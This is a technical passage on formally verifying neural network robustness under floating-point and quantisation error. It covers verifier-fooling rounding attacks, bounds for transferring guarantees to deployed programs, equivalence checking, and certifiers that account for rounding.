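Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether rounding can invalidate a verifier's result. They used MIPVerify, a local verifier that is complete in exact arithmetic, and ran each network with five PyTorch implementations of its convolutional layers. They adjusted the brightness of 32 images from each of two datasets, looking for versions that MIPVerify only just declared robust. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an allowed change to the image that altered the predicted class.

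All five implementations used the same weights, but the number of failures ranged from 8 to 32. The highest number came from a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors. The software library can therefore affect whether a borderline image is robust.

The verifier's own calculations can also be wrong. MIPVerify and TwoSafe both use the Gurobi solver, which works with double-precision numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who designs the network can exploit rounding to mislead a complete verifier about the network's robustness. This matters to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

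Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection. CROWN, one such verifier, certified none of Jia and Rinard's borderline images. But when Jia and Rinard could choose the network's weights, they were able to make CROWN give wrong results too.

The allowance for rounding has to be in δ because rounding changes the output however close two inputs are. Jia and Rinard reject the alternative of verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary because nothing guarantees that the extra distance is enough.

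### Carrying a guarantee over to the device

Let f be the verified network and g the program on the device. Suppose their outputs differ by at most η on every input in the domain, and f satisfies the output-difference property for ε and δ. For any two inputs x and y in the domain within ε of each other,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − g(y)| ≤ η + δ + η

The program therefore satisfies the property for ε and δ + 2η. The error counts twice because g may be too high on one input and too low on the other.

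For the small example network, ε = 0.1 gives δ = 0.2. In 16-bit floating point, rounding in the three additions and subtractions changes the output by less than 0.002, so the program's δ is below 0.204. In 32-bit arithmetic, η is below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows some larger changes, which we can still work out by hand.

| Change on the device | η | Bound δ + 2η | Actual largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
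| Output rounded to 256 levels between 0 and 2 | 0.0039 | 0.208 | 0.204 |
| Weight of x₂ in the second neuron changed from −1 to −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| The same weight pruned to 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The rule works well when η is much smaller than δ, as with rounding. For the pruned network, the bound is more than seven times too high. A pruned network is still an ordinary ReLU network, so verifying it directly is usually better.

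We can tighten the rule if we know the sign of the error. If g(x) − f(x) always lies between a and b, the bound is δ + (b − a). Changing the weight to −0.9 raises the output by between 0 and 0.1, so the bound falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A constant offset has no effect on robustness.

In the cruise control study, the two errors added up to 0.1298, and the tolerance was 0.14. The program on the device adds a third error of at most η, the difference between g and f on the disturbed image. The bound η counts only once because the ordinary error is measured on the original network f. The safety argument therefore holds as long as η is at most 0.0102. If the device stored its distance estimate in 8 bits over the range from 0.5 to 1.9, rounding the estimate could by itself add an error of 0.0027, about a quarter of this allowance.

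### Confident predictions after quantisation

For classifiers, let η be the largest change in any class score. The ratio of the winning class's softmax confidence to the remaining probability then changes by a factor of at most e^(2η). If the symmetric confidence definition holds for f at a threshold τ of at least 0.5, it holds for g at the higher threshold τ′ with

ln(τ′/(1 − τ′)) = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) + 2η

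If g classifies two inputs with confidence above τ′, then f gives each input the same class as g does, with confidence above τ. If the inputs are also within ε of each other, the proof for f shows that their classes are equal.

TwoSafe proved the symmetric property for the CERN particle classifier at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.8. If an FPGA version changed each score by at most 0.05, the guarantee would hold for confidence above 0.816.

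The asymmetric definition does not transfer this way. It requires that f's class not change when the input is disturbed, but f's margin at the disturbed input may be almost zero, so a tiny rounding error can change the class in g. For the guarantee to hold for g, the verifier would have to prove that the margin stays above 2η.

Low input precision can also make a proof irrelevant. If the FPGA stores inputs with eight binary digits after the point, neighbouring values are about 0.0039 apart. No two different inputs on the device are within 0.001 of each other, so a proof for ε = 0.001 covers no change in input that the device can represent.

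### How equivalence checkers find η

Testing both versions on sample inputs gives only a lower bound on η. An equivalence checker proves an upper bound for a whole input region. VeryDiff, the tool TwoSafe builds on, does this for two ReLU networks with the same number of layers.

In the small network, changing the weight to −0.9 raises the second neuron's input by 0.1x₂, which lies between 0 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference and the output weight is 1, so η is at most 0.1. To find the smallest provable η, a user can repeat the check with different limits.

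For this kind of property, Teuber and colleagues report that VeryDiff was typically more than ten times faster than the competing tool in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times faster in the ninth. The problem is still hard in the worst case, because proving that two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete. Finding a violation is therefore as hard as any problem in NP.

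VeryDiff can account for rounded weights, because the rounded weights define another ReLU network. It does not model the rounding of intermediate values, which needs a separate bound. The two bounds add up, so if rounding the weights changes the output by at most 0.01 and rounding the intermediate values changes it by at most 0.002, η is at most 0.012. Teuber and colleagues also mention QEBVerif, a sound and complete tool designed for quantised networks.

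### Verifying integer networks directly

Integer arithmetic removes one source of uncertainty, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the sum does not overflow. A verifier can therefore model the device's calculation exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest training networks whose weights and values all lie on fixed grids. If the grids are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes any floating-point error. They describe existing verifiers for binarised networks, which are quantised to only two possible values, as sound and complete.

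Verification is still hard despite this exactness. Binarised neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network can represent any logical formula. Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and one extra input is also 1. Flipping the extra input can then change the output if and only if some setting of the other inputs makes the formula true. Refuting global robustness to a single flipped input is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

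Networks with 8-bit values add another difficulty. A stable ReLU is linear in a real-valued network, but the program on the device may round the ReLU's output, which turns the linear function into a step function. An exact MILP then needs an integer variable to select the step, and two copies of the network need two sets of these variables.

SABRE, TwoSafe and VHAGaR use real-valued models, so their global proofs apply to an integer program only with a bound, such as η, on the difference between the model's outputs and the program's. QEBVerif can supply this bound by comparing a network with its quantised version, but that comparison alone does not prove that the program gives similar outputs for different inputs.

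For very small input spaces, engineers can test every input instead. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, so running them all and comparing neighbouring outputs takes a fraction of a second. Five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take almost 13 days at a million runs per second on one processor, and images have far too many combinations to test. If the finished program always gives the same output for the same input, this test is a proof, and it covers any changes the compiler made.

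### A certifier with verified code

Programming errors can also invalidate a guarantee. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code for GloRo networks, which use a Lipschitz bound to certify each prediction. They found two bugs and a rounding problem. One bug made the code underestimate Lipschitz constants when weights were very small. On a specially modified network, the code reported that 98.42% of the MNIST test images were correctly classified and certified, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

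The replacement program is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets a formal specification. The theorem states that if the program certifies a list of class scores for a given ε, any input that produces those scores keeps its class under every change of Euclidean length at most ε. The proof covers both the calculation of the Lipschitz bounds and the final comparison of scores.

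The Dafny program uses Gram iteration instead of the power method. Gram iteration approaches each layer's norm from above, so stopping early cannot make the result unsafe. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the norm, and undoes the repeated squaring with further square roots. For the first layer of the small network, the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, approaching the true norm of √2, or about 1.41.

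Calculating the bounds, which is done once per network, took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, about 20 minutes for a Fashion MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying an output then took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, including reading and printing the data.

The verified code still leaves several gaps:

- The specification describes a network that calculates with real numbers. The certifier itself uses exact fractions, but the scores it receives come from a network that rounds.
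- It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.
- The proof assumes some standard mathematical facts about norms without deriving them in Dafny.

### Certificates that include rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether the Lipschitz bounds were loose enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. He found false certificates for all three networks above, but only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none for any test image at the values of ε used in the original evaluation, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

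The result changed when he altered the networks to amplify rounding errors. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and their Lipschitz constants stayed the same, but the search found counterexamples to 24 certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. It may have missed others. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding therefore seems a minor practical risk, but a certifier that ignores it cannot detect a network that someone has tampered with.

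Murray's new certifier bounds the rounding error layer by layer. It certifies an input x if, for every rival class,

observed margin − Kε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0

K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. E(x) bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every input within ε of x. As in the transfer rule, the error counts once for each run.

The table shows the share of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset with 28 features per example. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run, which developers can make before deployment.

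| Dataset | ε | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding bound grows with the size of the input values, and CIFAR-10 images have large Euclidean norms compared with the small ε. The size of the network is not the cause, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points.

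The method is also faster than the Dafny program. It calculates the norms in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven error bound, which cuts preparation time for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds.

Each certificate still applies to a single input, but the rounding bound could support a global guarantee. The bound depends on the input only through its norm, so the largest norm in the domain gives a bound that holds for every input. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the largest norm is 28.

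The bound holds regardless of the order in which the device adds the products. But it assumes standard rounding, and some software departs from this by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. Murray avoided TensorFlow in his tests for this reason and gives adjusted formulas for such software. He checked the main theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but not these adjustments or the 2,000 lines of Python that carry out the certification.

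For many embedded systems, the number format is the bigger obstacle. In 16-bit floating point, the error bounds were so large that the method certified no input on any of the tested networks. The method also does not cover integer arithmetic.
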